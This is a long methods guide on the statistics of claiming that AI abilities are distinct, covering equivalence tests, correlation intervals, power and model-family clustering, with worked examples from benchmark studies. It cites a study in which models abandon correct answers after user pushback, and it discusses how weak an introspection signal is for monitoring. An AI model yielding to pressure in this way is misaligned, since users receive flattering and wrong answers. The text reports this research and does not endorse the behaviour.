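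Removing the average of five equally weighted tests from each test forces the correlations between them to average about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. This may explain the negative average in Krakauer's results. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights on the first component, and after removing that component, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 between them. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as models gaining one ability at the expense of another, but the procedure alone would have produced almost exactly this average. Some pairs were far from it, including 0.59 for MATH and GPQA Diamond, and −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Those could reflect real specialization, although they come from 19 models and the remaining 10% of the variance.

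Leaving both tests out of the index avoids the forced negative correlation, but the adjustment can still remove an ability that both tests measure. If finding and fixing bugs both require planning, and so do most of the benchmarks in the index, the adjustment removes the effect of planning from both scores. The partial correlation then shows only whether finding and fixing bugs share something that the other benchmarks do not. A laboratory hoping to replace one test with the other should look at the unadjusted correlation, because planning is part of what makes a model good at both tasks, even if it also helps with other tasks.

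### Two explanations for a general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in benchmark scores after general capability is accounted for. The first principal component captured about half the variance, and the second was borderline under parallel analysis. The second component had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

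This second component may reflect developers' priorities more than how abilities are related. According to Epoch AI, it matches the apparent priorities of Anthropic, which has concentrated on coding and other work by AI agents. If two companies had chosen different priorities, the component might have combined different skills.

The same uncertainty applies to the general factor. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

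## Equivalence tests and arguing from a null result

A dissociation claim usually depends on a null result, such as an update that lowered a model's score for fixing bugs but not for finding them, or two sets of scores that did not correlate. Researchers often support this part of the claim with a nonsignificant p-value, as Sakhawat and Sadab did with their eight models. But a study that is too small or too noisy will tend to produce one even if there is a real effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a nonsignificant finding wrongly treated it as showing no effect.

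An equivalence test uses significance tests to show that an effect is too small to matter, since they cannot show that it is exactly zero. The standard version is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing drugs. Lakens (2017) adapted it for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

### Two one-sided tests

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and its score for fixing bugs drops. The developer wants to claim that the retraining spared its ability to find them, and has decided in advance that a change of less than 3 percentage points in either direction would not matter. That is the margin. An ordinary test starts by assuming that nothing changed. The equivalence test starts by assuming that something important did, and tries to reject two hypotheses:

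- The finding score fell by 3 points or more.
- The finding score rose by 3 points or more.

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that any change is smaller than 3 points.

Both versions of the model take the same 1,000 finding tasks. The original solves 700 and the retrained version 690, a change of −1 point. The retrained version fails 60 tasks that the original solved, and solves 50 that the original failed. Only these 110 tasks contribute to the standard error, which measures how much the change would typically vary by chance:

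√(60 + 50 − (60 − 50)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05 points

The observed change is 2 points above −3, or 1.91 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.028. It is 4 points below +3, or 3.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value below 0.001. Both are under 0.05, so the two versions are equivalent within 3 points.

A confidence interval gives the same answer. The 90% interval for the change is −1 ± 1.645 × 1.05, or −2.7 to 0.7 points, and the test shows equivalence whenever the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

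With 200 tasks and the same success rates, the interval would be −4.9 to 2.9, too wide to support the claim. Yet the ordinary test for a change gives a p-value of 0.67 with 200 tasks and 0.34 with 1,000. A developer who took a high p-value as evidence of no change would find the smaller study more convincing.

A difference test and an equivalence test run on the same data can show a difference, equivalence, both or neither. Both can happen when a study is precise enough to detect a trivial effect. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models did equally well in the two languages, within a margin of 10 points. All 12 passed, even though four had statistically significant gaps, none larger than 4.8 points. If neither test succeeds, the data are inconclusive. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small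 groups whose heart rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.28) but were not shown to be equivalent within 3 beats per minute either.

The interval describes whatever the researchers treated as separate observations. In the invented example, these are tasks, so the result concerns one retrained model. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two methods of reading a model's internal activity and treats ten models as the observations, so its result is about models in general. With few observations, the multiplier must be larger than 1.645 because the standard error is uncertain. The multiplier is 1.83 for ten observations and 2.92 for three, which is the number of runs behind one equivalence result in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026).

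### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest change that would affect a decision or a theory. A laboratory might ask how large a drop in bug-finding performance would make it cancel an update. Tomek and colleagues show how to derive a margin from a rival explanation. In their example, a drug weakens muscles, perhaps by making them more acidic. The pH would have to change by about 0.3 to explain the weakness, so they suggest a margin of 0.1. If the measured change is smaller than 0.1, acidity is not a sufficient explanation.

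The same reasoning applies to a dissociation. Suppose other updates that lower the fixing score by 8 points usually lower the finding score by about 6. If both scores depended on one debugging skill, a new update that lowered fixing by 8 points should also lower finding by about 6. Showing that finding changed by less than 3 points would then be evidence against a single skill.

When theory doesn't help in choosing the margin, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. With 100 people in each of two groups, that would be about 0.41 standard deviations. This margin accurately reflects what the study can rule out, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim, because the developer who runs the fewest tests gets the widest margin.

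Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result is equivalent within a wide enough margin. The retrained model in the example passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with 2. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared prediction errors for ten pairs of model designs. Five pairs were equivalent within 0.02 and all ten within 0.03. Someone who chose the margin after seeing these results could report either that the designs were interchangeable or that half the pairs had failed.

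Even a well-chosen margin is not enough if the test could not have detected the effect. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators score documents translated by a single system and documents stitched together from the translations of several. The scores were equivalent within a prespecified margin of 3 points out of 100. But the scoring had missed a difference that readers could see. When other raters compared matched passages and chose the one that seemed to be the work of a single translator, they were right 87.3% of the time. A developer who claims that an update left an ability intact needs a positive control, such as a deliberately weakened model that scores lower on the same test.

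### Intervals for correlations

Equivalence tests also work for correlations, but correlations need a different kind of interval. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so estimates of a strong one have little room to be too high and plenty to be too low. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near −1 and 1 to remove most of this asymmetry:

z = atanh(r) = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n independent subjects, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. Researchers calculate the interval for z and then convert its endpoints back to correlations with the inverse function, tanh.

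The wide interval for the five invented models at the start comes from this approximation. Their correlation of 0.6 gives z = 0.69, with a standard error of 1/√2, or 0.71. The 95% interval for z is −0.69 to 2.08, which converts back to correlations of −0.60 to 0.97.

Rank correlations vary slightly more. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses an adjustment that Bonett and Wright studied, which changes the standard error to

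√((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3))

With this adjustment, the interval for a rank correlation of 0.6 among five models becomes −0.67 to 0.98. The adjustment barely changes the interval for weak correlations, but it widens the interval for z by about 15% when the correlation is 0.8.

These formulas are approximations. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the equivalence test for correlations does not keep its stated error rate with small samples and narrow margins. The bootstrap is an alternative. It draws many new samples at random from the original subjects, with repeats allowed, and records how much the correlation varies across them. *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs* used it for the rank correlation between problem gambling and spending on collectible cards in shops. The 95% interval ran from −0.003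 to 0.155, inside the study's margin of 0.2.

### "Distinct" and "nearly independent"

The same test can show that two abilities are distinct or that they are nearly independent, but the margins differ. To count as distinct, the abilities must have a correlation, after correction for noise, that lies below a ceiling such as 0.85 or 0.9 and above the negative of that ceiling. To count as nearly independent, they must have a corrected correlation in a narrow band around zero, such as −0.2 to 0.2.

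Suppose 40 unrelated models take the finding and fixing tests, whose reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The scores correlate at 0.2, with a p-value of 0.22 and a 90% interval of −0.07 to 0.44. Dividing by √(0.9 × 0.8) to correct for noise gives an estimate of 0.24 and an interval of −0.08 to 0.52, if we treat the reliabilities as known.

The whole interval lies far below 0.9, so the 40 models are good evidence that the abilities are distinct. They do not support the stronger claim that the abilities are nearly independent, because a correlation of 0.5 is still plausible. It would therefore be wrong to cite the p-value as proof of independence.

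A significant correlation can also be good evidence that two abilities are distinct. If 200 models had produced a correlation of 0.5, the corrected interval would be 0.48 to 0.69. That interval rules out both near-independence and a single ability.

Pieters and colleagues say the choice of ceiling is widely debated, and some researchers use 1. With that ceiling, two abilities that correlate at 0.99 could count as distinct if the study were large enough. A laboratory hoping to drop a test can choose a ceiling based on how much of the variation in that test's scores would be left unexplained, which is 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and 28% at 0.85.

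Claims of near-independence also need the correction for noise. If two tests of the same ability each had a reliability of only 0.1, their scores would correlate at about 0.1. A large enough study would show that this correlation lies within the band from −0.2 to 0.2, and without the correction, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the tests measure two nearly independent abilities.

Narrow bands also require large samples. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* preregistered a band from −0.15 to 0.15 for its human participants. Even if the true correlation were zero, a study would need nearly 400 people for an 80% chance of passing with that band. Most studies of AI models include far fewer unrelated models than that.

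### Comparing the effects on two tasks

As with brain-injured patients, a significant effect on one task and a nonsignificant effect on the other do not establish a dissociation. Researchers also need to test the difference between the two effects. Gelman and Stern made this point in the title of a 2006 article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, a guide for teachers, uses their numbers in an invented experiment on mice. Drug A lengthens the time mice can stay on a rotating rod by 25 seconds, with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012). Drug B lengthens it by 10 seconds, also with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.32). These results do not show that A works better than B, because the difference between them is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and could easily be chance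 (p = 0.29).

The mistake is common in studies that claim an effect is specific. In one experiment, the hormone oxytocin significantly affected how much money people handed over in a game that involved trust (p = 0.04, one-sided) but not in a game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that "oxytocin specifically affects trust in interpersonal interactions". *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* points out that they never tested whether the two effects differed.

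Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, checked 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. Only 48 reported a difference after comparing the effect between the sexes. In another 18, the researchers made that comparison and reported that the difference was not significant. In 111, the researchers tested each sex separately and treated a significant result in one but not the other as a difference.

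The table shows three invented updates to the debugging model. The change in fixing has a standard error of 1.5 points and the change in finding has a standard error of 1.05, so the difference between the two changes has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.05²), or 1.83 points.

| Change in fixing | Change in finding | 90% interval for finding | Difference between the changes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
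| −4 | −1 | −2.7 to 0.7 | 3 (p = 0.10) | Finding is spared, but the effects may be equal |
| −12 | −5 | −6.7 to −3.3 | 7 (p < 0.001) | The effects differ, but finding is not spared |
| −8 | −1 | −2.7 to 0.7 | 7 (p < 0.001) | Single dissociation |

With a margin of 3 points, only the last update shows a single dissociation. In that update, fixing fell, it fell by more than finding did, and any change in finding was too small to matter. Even there, the difference in percentage points may disappear on another scale, such as odds.

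### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is another way to find support for a null result. It compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, such as no change and a change of some typical size. For the finding score, which changed by −1 point with a standard error of 1.05, the factor depends heavily on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative is a bell curve of possible changes with a standard deviation of 5 points, the data are about 3 times as probable under no change as under the alternative. With a standard deviation of 1 point, they are only 1.1 times as probable.

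Researchers must decide which changes are too small to matter to run an equivalence test, and which changes are plausible to compute a Bayes factor. Equivalence tests limit how often researchers will be wrong in the long run, while Bayes factors show how far the data should shift their beliefs. The two are complementary, and Lakens notes that researchers can report them together. The equivalence test seems more useful to a developer deciding whether to release an update, because it directly tests whether the loss could be large enough to matter.

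### An audit of "near-lossless" compression

AI developers can compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They often make a null claim about the compressed model, for example that it is "near-lossless", meaning that it does about as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents. None came with a margin stated in advance, and ten came with no number, only words such as "negligible". None came with the models' answers to individual questions, which other researchers would need to run an equivalence test.

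The number of questions was a smaller problem. For five of the 16 claims, too little was reported to tell whether there were enough. Estimates of how often compression changes individual answers suggest that ten of the other 11 had enough questions for an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, although nobody reported one.

The number of questions an equivalence test needs depends on how often the two models differ on individual questions, not on how hard the questions are. Compressing a model typically changed whether it was right on 14% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but on 4.8% in GPQA, a harder science test. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that MMLU needs 2,164 questions and GPQA needs 749. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement, to 8,656 for MMLU.

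These numbers are too low for the 80% power that Singh states. Two equally good models can fail the equivalence test by chance in either direction, but Singh's formula accounts for only one direction. With 2,164 questions, equally good models would pass about 60% of the time. Lakens's formula accounts for both directions and gives about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA. The correction does not change the conclusion about the ten larger evaluations, which had enough questions even for a margin of 1 point.

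Singh also analyzed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 71% of them, the data could neither establish equivalence within 2 points nor detect a difference. In 145, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since a tiny disturbance can change the answer to a question that a model barely gets right. Even so, the same accuracy does not show that a model's abilities are unchanged. An update could leave a model's finding score the same while making it better at spotting one kind of bug and worse at another.

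### Reporting the tightest margin

Researchers can also report the smallest margin at which their data would pass the equivalence test, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For the retrained debugging model, it is 2.7 points. Readers can then compare it with the margin that matters to them.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method to test whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal activity. Ferrara altered the activity in some trials and asked the model in every trial whether anything had changed. The score is the chance that the model's report points more strongly to a change in an altered trial than in an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored about 50.07%. A 95% interval for a related measure excluded zero, so the models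 did better than chance by the usual standard. But the data also ruled out an advantage of more than 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, and of more than 0.15 at a much stricter level. Ferrara reasonably concludes that no monitoring system could use a signal this weak.

Ferrara also included positive controls. A model trained to report such alterations was right in all 200 test trials, and a simple classifier could detect the alterations from the internal activity of both models in the main experiment. Those two models' answers therefore failed to convey information that their internal activity contained.

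The method only postpones the choice of a margin, although Ferrara presents it as a way to avoid choosing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins calculated from the data "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as declarations of equivalence. Someone still has to argue that 0.15 points is negligible, which is easy here but would be harder for a bound of 5 points.

The bound also covers only chance variation, not the researcher's choices. Ferrara dropped pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as reports of no change would have reversed the direction of the estimate and made it about 30 times as large, well outside the published bound. Although the study tested eight models, the 11,216 pairs came from two of them. The narrow interval shows what to expect from more trials with those two models, but it provides little evidence about how much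 other models might differ.

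## What a small cohort of models can show

A correlation between two abilities describes how models differ from one another, so its sample size is the number of models in the cohort. Sakhawat and Sadab's tournament had 280 games but only eight models. More games between those models would have made their ratings more reliable but provided no information about other models.

### Cohorts of 8 to 79 models

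The table shows the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant in cohorts of different sizes. It also gives the 95% confidence interval around 0.33, the correlation observed in the tournament.

| Models | Smallest significant correlation | 95% interval around 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.49 to 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.51 | −0.22 to 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.36 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| 53 | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.55 |
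| 79 | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.51 |

For n models, the smallest significant correlation is

t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the two-sided 5% cutoff from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With eight models, t is 2.45, which gives 0.71. The intervals come from Fisher's transformation. Both columns assume that the models are independent random draws from a larger population and that their scores follow a joint normal distribution. They also describe the correlation between scores, which equals the correlation between abilities only if the scores are free of noise. Rank correlations need slightly larger values, such as 0.74 for eight models.

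Studies of small cohorts overestimate the correlations they detect. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would find a significant correlation only about 23% of the time, and almost every significant estimate would be 0.71 or more.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine tests of persuasion on 15 models. The paper gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation among 15 models when the true value is near zero. That is precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none, but not to tell moderate agreement from either. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling each test's questions or conversations, so they do not account for the choice of models. To check the effect of that choice, the paper also uses a jackknife, which repeats the calculation with each model left out in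 turn.

### How many models a claim needs

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The table gives the number of models needed for 80% power, under the same assumptions as before.

| What the study must show | True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| The correlation is not zero | 0.33 | 70 |
| The correlation is not zero | 0.5 | 29 |
| The correlation is not zero | 0.7 | 14 |
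| The correlation lies between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 93 |
| The correlation is below 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 |
| The correlation is below 0.9 | 0.8 | 48 |

The first three rows come from

((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3

where 1.96 is the cutoff for significance and 0.84 is the extra distance that gives 80% power. The fourth row is an equivalence test. It uses 1.645 and 1.28 instead, because a true zero can fail the test by chance in either direction, and it divides by atanh(0.3). For the last two rows, the numerator is 1.645 + 0.84 and the denominator is the gap between atanh(0.9) and atanh(r).

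Showing that two abilities are distinct can take far fewer models than showing that they are nearly independent. Twenty models are enough to show that a correlation is below 0.9 when its true value is 0.7, but it would take about 212 to show that a correlation is within 0.2 of zero when its true value is zero.

Noise in the tests raises the number of models needed. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5, but the tests have reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.77. The scores would then correlate at only about 0.33, so detecting the relationship would take 70 models instead of 29. Doubling the number of questions in each test would raise the reliabilities to 0.73 and 0.87 and lower the requirement to about 48 models. Adding more questions could not lower it below 29.

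### Models from the same family

The tables count every model as a separate piece of evidence, but models in the same family, which share a developer, a base model or a training lineage, tend to have similar strengths. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models from eight families that process both images and text, and measured how often pairs of models were right and wrong on the same questions. The correlation averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Both correlations are partly due to some questions being hard for every model, so the gap between them is a better sign of family resemblance. The study estimates that the 17 models are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters when their answers are pooled, but this estimate does not apply to correlating two abilities.

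Statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the formula for observations in groups of size m, where ρ is the correlation between members of the same group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models defer to users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt correlated at 0.171, which made the design effect 5.15. The 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been.

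This formula is for an average. For a correlation between two unrelated abilities, ρ is the product of the family correlations on the two tests, because clustering does harm only if it affects both. Suppose a cohort has 30 models in six families of five, and models in the same family correlate at 0.7 on each test. The design effect is

1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.96

so the 30 models are worth about ten. The smallest significant correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.63.

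One remedy is to drop near-duplicates. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all correlated below 0.8 with one another. This cutoff may still keep many models from the same family, since the average correlation within families in *Hidden Clones* was only 0.67.

Another remedy is to bootstrap by family, which means drawing whole families at random and keeping every model in each one. Desai and colleagues did this with 53 models from 31 families, using 5,000 rounds to get the interval when checking whether BBQ, the test of social bias, ranks models more like a reasoning test. Drawing individual models would have treated models from the same family as independent and probably made the interval too narrow. With only five or six families, even resampling by family tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because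 there are so few families to draw from.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) checked a surprising result in several of these ways. In the study, 28 models forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as the size of a treasury. Each model gave a range of possible values with probabilities, and the score penalized probability placed far from the outcome. More capable models tended to do worse on the most distant forecasts, with a rank correlation between capability and forecast quality of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). They tended to do better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, where the correlation was 0.45.

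Some of the 28 models were nearly the same. Two entries from the developer Mistral were one model under different names, and two versions of Grok differed only in a setting. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on smaller cohorts:

| Cohort | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 28 | −0.42 |
| Most capable model from each release lineage | 16 | −0.68 |
| Least capable model from each release lineage | 16 | −0.55 |
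| Most capable model from each provider | 7 | −0.54 (p = 0.22) |

The correlation was also negative in all 10,000 random cohorts with one model per lineage. Leaving out each provider in turn gave correlations from −0.35 to −0.53. Near-duplicate models therefore did not create the negative correlation, although its size remains uncertain.

### Which models, and how far apart

Even with independent models, a correlation depends on how widely they differ in ability, as in the earlier example of models released over several years or only a few months. Suppose that two scores correlate at r in one cohort, and that the spread of scores on one test is u times as large in another. If the relationship follows the same straight line in both cohorts, with the same scatter around it, the correlation in the second cohort is

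r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 if the spread halves, and rises to 0.94 if it doubles.

Two benchmarks can agree well across a wide range of models and still disagree about the top five. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) compared results from more than 40 benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement was lower among models with adjacent ranks than among the same number of models drawn at random, and the gap was larger in smaller sets.

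How closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models also depends on how many models are compared. Perlitz and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and found that Kendall's tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. For small sets of models chosen at random, the standard deviation of agreement approached 0.25. Agreement also depended on which benchmark was used for comparison. Across 20 random models, the second version of the Alpaca benchmark agreed with Chatbot Arena at 0.82 but with MT-Bench at only 0.57.

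One paper on benchmark agreement recommends using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range, and reporting agreement for both wide and narrow ranges of models. Better selection of models reduced the standard deviation of agreement from 0.31 to 0.20, and adding the paper's other recommendations, such as comparing against an average of several benchmarks, reduced it to 0.10. But ten models are too few for most claims about whether abilities are distinct, because a correlation across ten independent models must be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant.

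The best range of models to include depends on the decision. A laboratory that wants to drop a test for its newest models needs the correlation among similar models. A wider cohort would give a higher correlation, but much of it would come from differences between strong and weak models that the laboratory already knows about.

### Cohorts of four, five or six

The usual formulas for p-values are unreliable in very small cohorts. Researchers can instead use an exact permutation test, which counts the possible orders, as in the p-value of 42 out of 120 for the five invented models at the start. With n models and no ties, only two orders give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/n!, which is 0.083 for four models and 0.017 for five. No rank correlation among four models can therefore be significant at the 5% level, and among five models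 only a perfect one can be.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared its ranking of five models with four public rankings. The highest agreement was a Kendall's tau of 0.60, and 28 of the 120 possible orders would give a tau at least that far from zero (p = 0.23). The paper rightly reports these results as descriptive and not significant.

Merrill and colleagues ran permutation tests within single companies, looking at the quantities most prone to sudden decline. Among ten OpenAI models, capability and forecast quality correlated at −0.80 (p = 0.008). Among five Anthropic models, the correlation was −0.82, but 16 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that extreme, so the p-value is 0.13. A perfect ordering would have given 0.033, even with two models tied on capability, although Merrill and colleagues describe 0.13 as the lowest value that five models allow. The Anthropic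 result is inconclusive both because the cohort was small and because the ordering was imperfect.

A permutation test does not correct for having several models from the same family. It assumes that every order would be equally likely if the abilities were unrelated, which is false if models from the same family tend to rank together on both tests.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and then a user told them they were wrong. Jittham tested whether models that initially called more reviews genuine were also more likely to abandon correct answers. The correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.77, 95% interval roughly −0.85 to 0.70). Jittham is unusually careful with this result, calling it inconclusive in an appendix, noting that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models,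 and recommending at least 15 to 20. Even 15 to 20 models would give 80% power only for correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 or more.

The published scores also show how much one model can change the correlation in such a small cohort. Leaving out GPT-4.1, which called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, gives a correlation of 0.54 among the other five, while leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which called only 30.5% genuine, gives −0.70.

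The abstract of the same paper is less careful. It reports that more capable models changed more under pressure, but this is also a comparison among the same six models. On average, the models with extra reasoning training became 11.3 percentage points more likely to call a review genuine, and the others became 11.0 points more likely.

### Seventy-nine models of imagination and hallucination

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger cohort of 79 models from 18 providers. Each model answered the same 80 prompts once. Some prompts asked for a story consistent with a sheet of facts. Software scored every response for imagination (novelty that the prompt allowed) and hallucination (invention that the prompt did not allow). The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.41 across models, so the more imaginative models tended to hallucinate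 less.

Tang and colleagues simulated a cohort of 79 models and found that it had 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.31, or 0.45 after correcting for 63 comparisons. Fisher's transformation gives the same two values. But both calculations treat the models as independent, although 18 of the 79 came from OpenAI and the average model shared its provider with 7.6 others. If models from the same provider correlated at 0.45 on each score, the design effect would be about 2.5, and the 79 models would provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. The smallest correlation that the study could detect with 80% power would then rise from 0.31 to 0.48.

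The researchers also divided imagination into seven types and hallucination into nine, and scored them in three ways, which gave 189 correlations. After they corrected for the number of tests and applied two controls, 23 correlations remained significant, and 22 of those were negative.

If the same measurement raised the imagination score and lowered the hallucination score, the two would correlate automatically. As one control, Tang and colleagues used partial correlations to hold any shared scoring components fixed. This changed nothing in the strongest results because the scoring design had already kept the components separate, which is better than correcting for overlap afterward.

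The scores still came from the same responses, however, and this may explain much of the correlation. Fifty-five prompts had enough variation to analyze separately, and all 55 gave a negative correlation, with a median of −0.63. Tang and colleagues count this as replication, but the same 79 models produced every result. The correlations are also too strong to reflect general differences between models. The scores have reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.77 over 80 prompts, which implies that consistent differences between models make up only about 1.6% of the variation in imagination on a single prompt and 3.9% of the variation in hallucination. Such differences could produce a correlation no stronger than

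√(0.016 × 0.039) ≈ 0.03

The rest must come from how a model handled that particular prompt. For example, a response that ignores the fact sheet could lose points for imagination and gain points for hallucination.

Averaging over 80 prompts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the prompt-specific parts of the two scores correlate at −0.63, they contribute

−0.63 × √((1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.77)) ≈ −0.20

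to the correlation between the models' averages, or about half of the observed −0.41. The usual correction for noise would make matters worse by raising the estimate to −0.62, because it assumes that the noise in the two scores is unrelated. A simple check would be to take each model's imagination score from half of the prompts and its hallucination score from the other half.

A further problem is that one of the three scoring methods can create a negative correlation. To remove overlap between the imagination and hallucination scores, it subtracts part of each from the other. If two unrelated scores have the same spread, subtracting a tenth of each from the other makes them correlate at about −0.2. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.81, came from this method.

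The simplest method, which makes no such adjustment, found six significant correlations, all negative. But when the researchers left out one provider at a time, only one of the six remained in the worst case. Some of that loss reflects the smaller cohort.

The other control, for general capability, reduced the overall correlation from −0.41 to −0.09, but it may have removed too much because the capability measure was based partly on imagination scores. Human ratings of the same responses produced a correlation of only −0.14, with a 95% interval of −0.37 to 0.11. The evidence that imaginative models hallucinate less is therefore weaker than a cohort of 79 might suggest. The study better supports the claim that responses with more permitted invention tend to contain less forbidden invention.

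### More power from the same models

Researchers who cannot add models can still make a study more informative, but often only for a narrower claim.

| Design | What the study repeats | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Many questions per model | Questions | These particular models rank differently on the two tests |
| Hierarchical model of individual answers | Questions, within a fixed cohort | The abilities correlate this strongly after allowing for noise, within limits set by the number of models |
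| Several versions from one family | Sizes or releases | The pattern holds within this family |
| One model trained many times | Training runs | This kind of training has this effect on this model |

A hierarchical model estimates abilities and their correlation together from individual answers. A simple version uses Desai and colleagues' formula for a right answer and assumes that each AI model's two abilities come from a joint normal distribution with correlation r. This approach allows for noise and missing answers without a separate correction, and gives less weight to models with few answers. But r still describes variation among models, so with only eight models, the interval around a correlation of 0.33 would run from about −0.49 to 0.84 even with unlimited questions, unless the researchers built in strong assumptions about r.

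Desai and colleagues used a related design, a question-level analysis that compared one shared trait with two separate ones. It can show that two traits predict the answers of these 53 models better than one does. Extending that result to future models requires an argument that they will resemble the 53.

Comparing models question by question can also reveal differences that don't show up in their average scores. In the imagination study, differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variation in scores, and consistent differences between models for only 0.41%. A test that compared two models' scores on the same prompts found significant differences in imagination for 54 of the 1,653 pairs among the 58 models with complete data, while a test that didn't match scores by prompt found none. The first test supports claims about those 54 pairs, but they can't be treated as 54 independent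 subjects.

Jittham's study also provides stronger evidence about changes within each model than about correlations across the six models, because each model judged 200 reviews both before and after the user objected. All six called more reviews genuine afterward, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and the change was significant in five.

Comparing several versions of one model can show which differences matter within a family. Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All four versions forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics. The additional training made the long-range error at least ten times as large in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It had no such effect on any of the series that grew in a straight line. With 100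 epidemics per comparison, this is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but a claim about language models in general would rest on a single family.

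## Evidence from altering models and from their internal mechanisms

Testing one model before and after altering it avoids the main weakness of comparing different companies' products. The model's size, original training data and developer stay the same, so any change in its scores must come from the alteration or from chance.

The result applies only to that model and that kind of alteration until researchers repeat the experiment in other model families.

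### Designing the experiment

A sound experiment includes one alteration targeting each ability and a control alteration of the same size targeting neither. Researchers should apply each alteration at several strengths and test both abilities after every change. In the invented results below, researchers silence different parts of the debugging model. This kind of damage is called a lesion, by analogy with brain injury.

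| Parts silenced | Strength | Finding | Fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70 | 50 |
| Aimed at finding | Mild | 55 | 49 |
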